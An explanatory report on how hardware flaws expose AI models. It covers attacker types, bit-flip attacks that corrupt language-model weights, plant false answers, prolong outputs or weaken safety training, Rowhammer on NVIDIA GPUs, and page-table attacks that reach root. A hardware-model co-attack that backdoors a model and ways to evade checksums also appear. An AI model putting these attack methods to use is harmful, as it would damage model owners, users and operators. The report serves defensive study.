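# Hardware and the security of AI: how chips protect models and how their flaws expose them

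## What hardware does an AI model depend on, and who could attack it?

The hardware security of AI concerns how processors, memory and firmware protect the AI models that run on them, and how flaws in these parts let an attacker steal a model, damage it or change its answers. A trained model consists of a program and its weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. While the model is in use, the weights are stored in memory as electric charges, and a chip multiplies them with the user's input. However good the software is, an attacker who can read that memory can copy the model, and one who can alter it can change the model's answers.

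Engineers have long studied hardware flaws in ordinary processors and encryption chips, and AI chips inherited most of them. *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a report from the European standards body ETSI, defines a hardware vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that enables attack "through remote or physical access to system hardware". Remote access matters greatly because large models mostly run in data centres, where the model's owner, the cloud provider, other customers and the equipment makers all have some access to the same machine or control over it.

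### One request, from storage to answer

Llama 3 70B, for example, is an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 140 GB, according to the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server could run the model. The company lists the server's main parts as eight GPUs (graphics processors, now the usual chips for AI) with 288 GB of memory each, two CPUs (general-purpose processors), 2 TB of system memory, solid-state drives and fast network cards.

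The weights start on a drive. The server's eight large drives encrypt themselves, which helps if a thief takes one, but not once the machine has read the weights out. The weights then pass through system memory and over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its attached devices, into the GPU's own memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to process them. PCIe is also slow. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives a speed of 16 GB per second for one Google chip, close to 100 times slower than the chip's own memory. It is therefore more efficient to load the weights once and leave them in place.

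A program called a serving engine then feeds users' requests to the model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes an open-source one. After loading the weights, vLLM makes a trial run to measure how much GPU memory is left, and divides it into blocks for the key-value (KV) cache. This cache stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. It is also, in effect, a record of what the user wrote. In Llama 3 70B, the cache for a single user with 128,000 tokens of text takes up about 40 GB.

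When a question arrives over the network, the CPU splits it into tokens and puts it in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests to run next. The driver, the software the CPU uses to control the GPU, then copies their data to the GPU and starts the computation. The inference engine vLLM joins the chosen requests into one long sequence, and masks inside the computation keep one user's tokens from influencing another's. If two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM by default computes that part once and reuses the cached result. Different users' data therefore sits in the same memory at the same time, and software bookkeeping keeps it separate.

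A GPU spreads its work over tens to more than a hundred streaming multiprocessors, each of which handles thousands of threads at once. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) describes how the GPU's memory is arranged. Each multiprocessor has a small, fast L1 cache, and all of them share a larger L2 cache. Behind the caches is the GPU's main memory, a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge that the hardware must keep refreshing. Data-centre chips use a type of DRAM called HBM, and workstation cards commonly use GDDR.

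For each new token, the weights move from DRAM through the caches to the arithmetic units. How To Scale Your Model calculates how long this takes for a model of 200 billion weights on 32 of Google's chips. The weights come to 400 GB, or 12.5 GB per chip, and each chip's memory delivers about 1.23 TB per second, so each token takes at least roughly 10 milliseconds. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, one altered weight is therefore used in every later answer until someone reloads the model.

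Serving a model quickly usually takes several GPUs. Each computes part of every layer and sends its results to the others before the next layer can begin. According to NVIDIA, a single query to Llama 3.1 70B with 8,000 input tokens and 256 output tokens can require each GPU to send up to 20 GB of these results. NVIDIA's NVLink connections carry 900 GB per second per GPU in the Hopper generation and twice that in the later Blackwell generation, and they join as many as 72 GPUs in one rack. Intermediate results therefore constantly leave the chip that computed them. At the end of each pass, the engine picks a token and the loop starts over. The CPU turns the tokens back into text and sends out the answer.

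Firmware and the management controller control the parts that do this arithmetic. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device, which runs before and beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has small processors devoted to firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, one checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's control software before starting it, and another runs that software and manages the GPU's resources. The management controller, or BMC (baseboard management controller), is a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely. In the DGX B300, it has its own network port, offers a remote keyboard, screen and storage, and stays available even when the server has too few working power supplies to boot. An ETSI specification of May 2026 sorts all of this into a hardware layer, a basic software layer and a layer that supports AI applications.

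### How specialised chips change the problem

A CPU can run any program and handles long chains of decisions well, so it runs the operating system and directs the other chips. A GPU applies the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits matrix multiplication, most of a neural network's work. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the modern GPU as a collection of matrix-multiplying cores attached to fast memory. By that description, GPUs have come to resemble TPUs, the chips Google designed for machine learning. However, each GPU thread can follow its own path through a program, whereas in a TPU one control unit drives thousands of arithmetic units in step.

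Neural processors in phones, cameras and cars do similar arithmetic on the device itself, where a connection to a data centre would be too slow or unreliable. Programmable chips, or FPGAs, let the customer reconfigure the circuit after manufacture. Companies use them for custom accelerators, and a cloud provider can divide one FPGA among several customers.

Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) argue in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that specialisation often makes AI chips harder to attack. An AI accelerator typically runs a fixed sequence of operations, with no branches that depend on the data, so its timing reveals little about individual values. Many arithmetic units work at once, so someone who measures the chip's power use sees only their combined total. The weights are also a far larger secret than an encryption key. Those of Llama 3 70B come to more than a trillion bits, while a key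 has 128 or 256. Finally, a neural network tolerates small random errors, whereas one wrong bit ruins a key, so an attacker who wants to do damage must first work out which bits matter.

These obstacles are real, but the same regularity also helps the attacker. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the pattern of memory reads and writes shows where each layer begins and ends. Researchers have reconstructed a model's architecture from that pattern alone. The point about timing also doesn't apply to GPUs. Han and Talbot tested three generations of NVIDIA chips and found that the time a memory access takes depends on the addresses it touches. For the two newer generations, an exact formula describes this relationship. The researchers used such timings to recover a full encryption key from a program running on a GPU.

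That study also shows how little outsiders know about these chips. Almost every memory instruction on the GPU passes through the unit studied, yet earlier published work could not give the number of cycles it needs for one access. A defence can cover only known leaks, and whatever else the unit does is, in Han and Talbot's words, "untested, not safe". Gu and colleagues had the same difficulty with the GPU's security processors. NVIDIA shows some of these in diagrams without documenting what they do, and an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different processors for the same security task. The researchers had to infer the design by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip.

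Secrecy also slows attackers, and it may be the largest obstacle for those with modest means. It is less effective against attackers who can pay for months of reverse engineering, and it keeps independent researchers from finding flaws first. Finding a flaw late is a bigger problem in hardware than in software. ETSI notes that hardware fixes are often only partial, that a vulnerable device can be hard to reach, and that most of a deeply layered system is "inscrutable to any one party".

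### What needs protecting

Security engineers usually aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Lee and colleagues apply all three to AI. Confidentiality covers the model's weights, which can represent a large investment in data and computing, as well as users' inputs and the model's outputs, which may contain medical or commercial secrets. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists several such assets in a chip that serves language models, including the KV cache, which holds traces of user prompts, and the low-level instructions that schedule the chip's work.

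Integrity here means that the model gives the answer that its unaltered weights would give for the user's unaltered input. An attacker can turn the output into nonsense, corrupt the answers to only certain inputs, or degrade the model slowly, which is harder to notice. Availability means that the model answers when someone needs it. A delay is a nuisance in a chatbot but can be dangerous in a self-driving car.

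### Four attackers

What an attacker can do to these assets depends first of all on access.

A **co-tenant** is another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine or chip. *Cascade* (2026) gives a typical definition of a co-tenant attacker, who can run programs on the hardware that serves the model and send the model queries, but has no administrator rights or physical access to the machine. The attacker can use the hardware both parties share, mainly caches and memory, to look for side channels, which are physical or timing effects that reveal secret data, or to try Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of DRAM by rapidly accessing nearby rows.

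Han and Talbot demonstrated a simpler harm, slowing down another program on the same GPU. Using NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time, they slowed another program's matrix multiplication by up to 563 times on an H100 and 750 times on the older A100. When the queue for memory accesses is full, the GPU first serves the work that started earlier, so an attacker who always has a request ready can keep a program that started later waiting. The attack works only when programs share a GPU in this way and run on the same multiprocessor. A cloud provider can prevent it by giving each customer a whole GPU, but this leaves more hardware idle.

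An **operator** controls the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. The operator may be the cloud provider, a disloyal employee, or an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems. An operator often needs no hardware flaw, since full rights on the CPU can give access to the data it sends to the accelerator. Gu and colleagues add that an operator can watch the link between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, reach its settings through the BMC, and move a GPU from one customer to another. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate and encrypt a workload, are designed to keep the operator out, but they do not keep the service running. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI in the cloud, does not try to prevent denial of service because anyone who controls the infrastructure can cause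 it trivially.

A **person with physical access** might be a technician, a thief, or the owner of a phone that contains somebody else's model. DRAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off, so this attacker can pull out a memory module and read it in another machine. They can also flip bits with lasers or electromagnetic pulses. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack that extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

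What an attacker with physical access can reach depends on how the chip is packaged. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026), like many designers, treats the inside of the accelerator as trusted and all external memory and wiring as untrusted. HBM is hard to place in this division because it sits in the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks on HBM because opening the package is difficult and may well destroy the chip. GDDR lacks this protection because it sits in separate chips on the circuit board.

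A **supplier** can attack before the customer receives the hardware by adding a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that a chip factory or a seller of ready-made circuit blocks alters the multiplying circuit so that it passes the factory tests but wears out early. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the customer gives a finished language model to a company that builds it into a custom chip. The model may look harmless on trusted hardware and misbehave only on the chip the company delivers. Researchers devised both attacks, so they show what a supplier could do but not how often suppliers do it.

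On a machine without special protection, the four can reach the following.

| Attacker | Weights | Inputs and outputs | Correctness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | In part, through side channels | In part, through side channels | Through bit flips in shared memory | Can slow the model severely |
| Operator | Full access | Full access | Full control | Can stop the service at will |
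| Person with physical access | Through memory modules and unencrypted links | Through the same modules and links | Through faults from lasers, pulses or an unstable power supply | Can unplug or destroy the machine |
| Supplier | Through a hidden circuit that leaks data | Through a hidden circuit that leaks data | Through a hidden circuit that changes results | Through early wear or a drained battery |

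Attackers can move between these rows. A co-tenant who exploits a flaw in the CPU may gain administrator rights and effectively become an operator. A supplier may also work with whoever provided the model.

Attackers with the same access can also differ in skill and money. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND, an American research organisation, graded attackers from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. The experts it consulted largely agreed about ordinary hacking and regarded insiders as a significant source of risk, but their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and side channels. The table therefore shows which attacks are possible, but for three of its four rows specialists disagree about how likely they are.

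### ETSI's division of the subject

ETSI (2022) presented *The role of hardware in security of AI* as its first report on that subject. The report, by ETSI's industry group on securing AI, surveys known weaknesses, protections and research, and imposes no obligations.

The survey covers four connections between hardware and AI security. First, some hardware features protect a model, such as TEEs and roots of trust, the components whose correctness every later security check assumes. Second, a chip or server should meet certain requirements if a model is to be safe on it, which the survey covers in only a few paragraphs. Third, AI can help protect hardware, for instance through a classifier trained to detect Trojans or counterfeit chips. Fourth, hardware weaknesses can amplify attacks on AI, because a flaw in the chip may let an attacker reach a model that the software would otherwise have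 protected.

The survey's division has aged better than some of its contents. In 2022 the group knew of no trusted execution environment (TEE) for specialised AI chips and called this a "grey area". NVIDIA has since built one into its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, and ETSI's 2026 specification sets out the detailed requirements the survey lacked.

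## What happens to a model when a few stored bits change?

The simplest hardware fault that can harm a model is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or a 1 becomes 0. Radiation or an unstable supply voltage can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can flip one on purpose. Most flips in a model's weights make almost no difference, but a few ruin the model. Which flips do so depends first on how the computer encodes numbers.

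### How a computer stores a weight

The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent (a power of two) and ten hold the mantissa (the digits). If e and m are the exponent bits and the mantissa bits read as whole numbers, an ordinary weight has the value

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the example of a weight of 0.5, for which the exponent e is 14 and the mantissa m is 0. If the lowest mantissa bit flips, m becomes 1 and the weight becomes 0.500488, a change of less than a tenth of a percent. If the top exponent bit flips, e rises from 14 to 30 and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

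Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. In BF16, the same flip adds 128 to the exponent and turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. In either format, a weight of at least 1 but less than 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which studied faults in a model's calculations rather than in its stored weights, found BF16 more vulnerable than FP16 because of its larger exponent. Even in FP16, a model called Phi answered only 63% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly when the top exponent bit flipped, against 80 to 93% for flips in other positions.

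To save memory, operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits. In the INT8 format, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the computer multiplies by a scale factor. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the stored number by 128, the most any single flip can. With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 is stored as 50, and this flip turns it into −78, or −0.78. The error is large, but the new value still looks like an ordinary weight. The scale factors are more vulnerable because, as Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Rotated Robustness*, corrupting one alters every weight that shares it.

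### How one wrong weight spreads

Each output of a layer is the sum of the incoming values, each multiplied by its own weight. A change in one weight changes the output by that amount times the incoming value. If the incoming value is 0.1 and the weight jumps from 0.5 to 32,768, the output rises by almost 3,277, while neighbouring outputs may be around 1. The next layer multiplies this output by a separate weight for each of its own outputs, so the error reaches all of them. Language models also rescale their intermediate values at regular points by dividing them by their overall size, so one giant value shrinks all the others to nearly zero.

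NaN spreads even more thoroughly, because any sum that contains it is also NaN. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how NaN and infinite values pass through the attention and feed-forward layers, the two main parts of a language model. The damage also carries over to later tokens, since the model computes each new token from the earlier ones.

A flipped bit can do great harm without producing a giant weight if that weight is multiplied by an unusually large input. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, Liu and Chen found an input channel with values of up to about 6, while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip does about 30 times as much damage in that channel. The most harmful single bits they traced, in three models, all belonged to such channels, which is why 8-bit models can also fail from one flip.

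### How researchers find the bits that matter

A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, far too many to flip and test one by one. Researchers estimate the effect from the gradient, a quantity that also guides training. They run the model on some sample questions and compute its loss, a number that rises as the answers get worse. The gradient of a weight shows how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, which gives a rough prediction for a flip:

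change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight.

A bit ranks high if the model is sensitive to the weight it belongs to and flipping the bit changes that weight a lot. The predicted effect is reliable only for small changes, so researchers test the top candidates on the model itself.

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the best-known method of this kind, the progressive bit search, in 2019. It flips the most damaging bit it can find, recalculates the gradients for the altered model and looks for the next one. Yan, Lu and colleagues recount in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) that the attack cut the accuracy of ResNet, an image classifier, to 0.1% on the ImageNet test, about the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

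SBFA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, searches only among flips that keep a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, because a value like 32,768 is easy to spot and may crash the program. If that range is −1 to 1, the largest change allowed to a weight of 0.5 is to −0.5, made by flipping its sign bit. The search took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model with 14 billion weights.

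### What a few flips do to a language model

The researchers tested SBFA on seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. In BF16, one flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. Qwen3-14B had scored 77% on MMLU before the flip. Guessing would have earned 25%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers. When only INT8 weights were targeted, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven flips to reach their lowest accuracy.

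The damage extended beyond the questions used in the search. Flipping bits that the researchers had found with MMLU cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 23% to zero. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on a language model also reduced the accuracy of image-reading models built on it by at least half, without a new search.

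A model's size gives it little protection against a well-chosen bit flip. Guo and colleagues found 40 bits in Qwen3-14B, and 15 in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where a single flip could ruin the model's MMLU score. Yan, Lu and colleagues, however, found that larger models held up better under 5,000 flips. A model with 70 billion weights still had 58% accuracy, while one with 1.5 billion had 5%. Redundancy may well protect against widespread damage but still leave a few critical bits exposed.

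A model that stops working soon attracts attention, so later attacks leave it running and change something less obvious, such as the cost. A language model ends its answer by choosing a special end token. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) altered only the weights that determine this token's score, so that the model rarely chose it. The relative scores of all other tokens stayed the same, which helps to keep the text readable. They developed the method for quantised models and tested it on ten, with 1.5 to 16 billion weights. Flipping one to four bits made 90 to 100% of answers run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 260 tokens before the attack, and all of them reached the limit after one flip. The operator and the other users would pay for about eight times as much text.

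In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for bit flips that make a model give wrong answers in fluent language. Their search favours flips that lower the probability of the words that carry the correct answer, and penalises flips that make the text less natural. They tested five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips in INT8 and 100 in a 4-bit format. Llama 3.1 8B in INT8 fell from 65.7% to 7.6% on school mathematics, while its naturalness score, judged by GPT-4o, fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. When asked for the world's tallest mountain, the attacked model replied in a fluent sentence that it was Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

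However, the researchers had told the judge to be lenient and ignore whether the text was correct or coherent. When asked for the boiling point of water, the same model produced rambling text about wanting an answer "like 0.7C or 1.2C". A user would probably notice that something was wrong, though they might mistake it for an ordinary hallucination.

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a more selective attack, which plants false answers to two chosen questions, such as John Adams as the first US president. Flipping between 3 and 14 bits planted both answers in three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, in BF16 and INT8. Plausible falsehoods took far fewer flips. In one model, planting William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, took one flip, while planting the unrelated name Sakiko took eight.

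The researchers describe the effect on other questions as minor, which fits the results in mathematics and reading better than those in general knowledge. The attacked models scored 36 to 52% on the TriviaQA quiz, while Xu and colleagues had measured 71 to 75% for the same three models in INT8 before any attack. Differences between the two test set-ups may explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

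Flipped bits can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. SilentStriker left open whether such attacks work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) has since targeted the part of these models that selects the weights, to make them generate text in endless loops.

### Accidental flips

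All of these attacks depend on choosing the right bits. To test the effect of random flips, Liu and Chen flipped each bit in the main weights of an INT8 version of OPT-125M with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per trial. They ran 500 trials, each with a different random seed, and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The intact model had a perplexity of 25, and they counted anything above 100 as a severe failure. The model failed in 26 trials, or 5.2%, and its perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst one. The researchers then examined some of the failed trials and found single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

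In about 95% of the trials, the model still worked after some 200,000 random flips. If each failure came from one critical bit, roughly one flip in four million caused a failure. The same reasoning gives about one in 450 million for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials with nearly 16 million flips each. A single accidental flip in an 8-bit model is therefore almost certainly harmless. The rare exception can do serious damage, though, and an operator who assumes the model's size protects it won't be looking for one.

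This reassurance doesn't extend to floating-point models. In a 16-bit weight, one random flip in sixteen hits the top exponent bit, which in BF16 usually produces a huge number. Such a model is likely to fail much more often, but also more visibly. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults in a GPU's instructions. In 500 trials per bit position, flips in the lowest 13 bits were nearly harmless, and the top two bits were the most sensitive. Flips in the middle bits mainly caused errors that the system detected, rather than wrong answers.

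### Can an attacker really choose the bits?

SBFA, BitHydra, SilentStriker and TFL all assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and can flip the bits they select. The first assumption is reasonable for open-weight models. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes the usual attack, in which the attacker identifies the model from a few exchanges with it, downloads a copy and searches for critical bits at leisure. A company that keeps its weights secret is much safer unless someone steals them.

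Two results suggest that knowing a public model may be enough to attack a private variant of it. BitHydra fine-tuned three models (trained them further on new data) to make previously identified bits less useful, but the attack still drove 81 to 94% of answers to the length limit. Flips also carried over to image-reading models.

The assumption that an attacker can choose which bits to flip is harder to defend. In the main experiments on SBFA, BitHydra and SilentStriker, the researchers changed the weights in software. Their results show what a flip would do, but not that an attacker could cause one on the machines that run these models.

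TFL comes closer to a physical attack, using Rowhammer on an old desktop computer with 8 GB of DDR3 memory. It reports about 5.5 million bits that could flip, or roughly one in 12,500. About half would flip only from 0 to 1 and the rest only from 1 to 0, so an attacker has to place the critical weight where the right bit can flip in the right direction. The paper gives no separate results for models attacked on this computer, and in BF16 even the smallest of the three models would take up 16 GB, twice the machine's memory.

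Yan, Lu and colleagues report a complete attack in which physically flipping one bit cut a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero after about 32 seconds. This would be strong evidence, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with Rowhammer. They give an attack rate of at most about 480 per second. Memory normally refreshes each row at least every 64 milliseconds, which allows only about 30 accesses at that rate, while Rowhammer typically needs thousands. Perhaps they counted bursts of accesses rather than single ones. It is safer not to rely on the result until someone repeats the experiment.

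Other researchers have physically flipped bits in model weights in both CPU and GPU memory, so the threat isn't hypothetical. An attack that needs one or two well-placed flips is far more plausible than SilentStriker, which needs 50 or 100, because each flip requires a suitable place in memory.

Practitioners also disagree about which attacks are realistic. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) concerns bit flips in the KV cache, which the researchers again made in software. A corrupted cache block affects only requests that begin with the same text, while a corrupted weight affects every user. The researchers reported the weakness to the maintainers of vLLM and proposed a patch, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

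### Defences inside the model

Memory can correct some bit flips itself, and designers have also tried to make models tolerate the rest. The most obvious method is clipping, in which the operator records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and forces any value outside that range back into it. A weight of 32,768 would then do little harm. But SBFA is designed to keep the weights it changes within the range, and BitHydra can mostly work within it too. Even with clipping, BitHydra drove 98% of answers to the length limit on Qwen1.5-1.8B and 100% on Llama 3 8B. Clipping helped somewhat only on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, where the share fell from 99% to 79%.

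Protecting only the most critical bits is a weak defence because an attacker can flip others instead. When Guo and colleagues barred SBFA from the part of Llama 3.1 8B that held most of its critical bits, they found 18 critical bits elsewhere. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this defence with a defender who knew exactly which bits the attack would pick. Even with 100 of those bits blocked, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

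Rotation works on the large incoming values instead. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If Q is a matrix that only rotates or mirrors its input, multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing, so

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The operator stores the rotated weights QᵀW in place of W and rotates the inputs to match while the model runs. The model's answers stay the same apart from rounding. The rotation spreads a large value in one channel over many, so a flipped weight is no longer multiplied by one enormous input. In two dimensions, for example, the pair (a, 0) becomes (0.71a, 0.71a). When the value is spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, each channel carries 1/32 of the original value.

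Liu and Chen compared their defence, Rotated Robustness, with two older ones. RADAR computes a checksum, a short summary of the stored bits, for each group of 512 weights and disables any group whose checksum no longer matches. Forget and Rewire (FaR) adds redundancy by spreading the work of important connections over less important ones. They attacked eight INT8 models with a progressive bit search of up to 100 flips and measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H200 GPU for four of them. For three models, they also calculated how many bits an informed attacker would have to change to repeat a known one-bit fault.

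| Defence | Chosen flips until perplexity passes 100 | Slowdown in reading the prompt | Slowdown in writing the answer | Bits needed to repeat a one-bit fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | – | – | 1 |
| Checksums (RADAR) | At most 100 | 2 to 5% | None to 131% | 2 |
| Redundancy (FaR) | At most 46 | 149 to 759% | 51 to 221% | 1 to 6 |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to more than 100 | 5 to 14% | 0.5 to 10% | 1,906 to 12,197 |

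Rotation performed much better than the other defences, and it also prevented every severe failure in 1,000 random-flip trials on each of four models. However, its inventors made these measurements themselves. They had to write their own GPU versions of RADAR and FaR, which other researchers had built for smaller models and different chips, and they caution that the slowdowns don't reproduce the original ones. Part of the benefit also comes from rotation in general, since QuaRot, a rotation method designed to make quantisation more accurate, protected five of the eight models about equally well.

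The last column shows only how hard it is to recreate one particular fault. An attacker who searched the rotated model again might find an easier one. Rotation also leaves the scale factors, the word embeddings and the weights of the normalisation steps unprotected, and SBFA found critical bits among normalisation weights. Liu and Chen measured general damage to the model, so it is unclear how well rotation would protect against attacks on the output layer such as BitHydra and TFL.

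A second flip in the same group of weights can cancel the first flip's effect on the checksum, so an attacker who knows the scheme can evade detection with just two flips. In the random-flip trials, the checksum defense RADAR made matters worse by disabling so many groups that every model failed every time.

Both problems come from RADAR's short checksums and the way it repairs damage. An operator could instead compute a longer, cryptographic checksum of all the weights and reload the model if the checksum changed. A model that uses all its weights for each token already reads them all from memory each time, so a full check every few minutes should add little work by comparison. Xu and colleagues consider scanning billions of weights "prohibitively expensive", which may be true if the scan has to accompany every token. With periodic checks, users would still receive corrupted answers until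 the next check, and an attacker who could flip the bit once might do so again after the reload.

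## Can an attacker flip bits in a GPU's memory?

Attacks such as BitHydra and SilentStriker matter in practice only if someone can flip bits in the memory that holds the model, which is usually a GPU's. Since 2025, researchers have done this on several NVIDIA workstation cards with Rowhammer, a method first described for ordinary computer memory in 2014. They only needed to run an ordinary program on the card. In 2026 they used such flips to take over the whole computer. Nobody has yet publicly made Rowhammer work on a GPU with HBM, the memory used in the data-centre chips that serve most large models.

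### How Rowhammer works

DRAM stores each bit in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. A GDDR6 chip has 16 banks per channel, each with tens of thousands of rows. To read anything from a row, the chip must activate it, which means copying the whole row into a buffer. Each bank has only one buffer, so a program that alternates between reading two rows of the same bank causes an activation with every read.

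Each activation of a memory row makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. One activation is harmless, but thousands in quick succession can change a cell's charge enough that the chip reads the opposite value. The software rules that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent this, because the attacker never accesses the damaged row, which may belong to another program.

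DRAM's regular refreshes restore the lost charge. In GDDR6, the GPU sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command covers some of the rows, and every row is refreshed within 32 milliseconds. To flip a bit, an attacker has to fit enough activations between two refreshes of the same row. The number needed has fallen as manufacturers packed cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues give minimums in *GDDRHammer* of about 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type.

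Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory chip tracks the rows that programs activate most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. However, the chip can track only a few rows at a time. An attacker can activate many decoy rows along with the row used for the attack, so that the extra refreshes go to the decoys' neighbours instead. According to Hu and colleagues, decoys made Rowhammer work again on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules.

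### Why GPUs looked safer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes several obstacles that kept researchers from repeating this on GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't publish how memory addresses map to banks and rows, and it hides physical addresses even from privileged software, so an attacker doesn't know which rows are neighbours.

GPU memory is also slow to respond. One access takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU, so a simple attack program that waits for each access to finish can make only about 100,000 activations per refresh period. Divided among 20 rows, that is 5,000 per row, while flipping a bit took at least 12,300 on the cards that researchers later measured. The refresh period was also short, about 22 milliseconds on the card in the study, compared with 32 for DDR5. GDDR6 also has its own undocumented version of target row refresh, and researchers had no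 open test equipment to examine it.

The attack still worked. An access takes longer when the bank must first close another row, so the researchers could work out from timing alone which addresses share a bank. They ran many threads in parallel to get close to the physical limit of about 500,000 activations per refresh period. They also timed the accesses to match the refresh commands, which made the decoys work more reliably.

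Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 and its error correction switched off. They targeted 4 of its 384 memory banks and found 8 bits that would flip, with at least one in each of the 4 banks. Some flips could hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. In tests on five image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), a single such flip lowered each model's accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points. In one case, according to the project website, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

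To reach someone else's model, the attacker must share a GPU with the model's owner, for example in a cloud service where customers take turns on one card. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own memory, then releases that memory at the right moment so that the victim's weights are stored there. SilentStriker needs dozens of flips, so an attack like it isn't realistic on a card with so few weak cells.

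### From damaged weights to control of the machine

In April 2026, three research groups disclosed attacks that avoid this problem by flipping a bit in a page table rather than in the model. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same DRAM as everything else, and a program normally can't edit its own. But if a flip changes the location in one entry, that entry may point to another of the program's page tables. The program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory.

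After that, the attacker can read the entire model and overwrite any weights without flipping more bits, so an attack that needs 100 precise changes becomes as practical as one that needs a single change.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory and to steal secret keys from a program that used NVIDIA's encryption library. They also altered one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. This change leaves the weights intact, so a checksum of the weights would not detect it.

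The attacks also reach the computer's main memory. Each page-table entry has a field that shows whether the data is in the GPU's memory or main memory. An attacker who changes this field can make the GPU read and write main memory, including the part that holds the operating system. The usual protection is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which limits each device to the main memory the operating system has assigned to it. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

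GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver exchanges data with the GPU through a part of main memory that has to stay open to the card. Lin and colleagues corrupted data there that the driver accepts without checking. The corrupted data caused the driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges, to overwrite protected memory. This gave the attacker a root shell, a command line with complete control of the computer.

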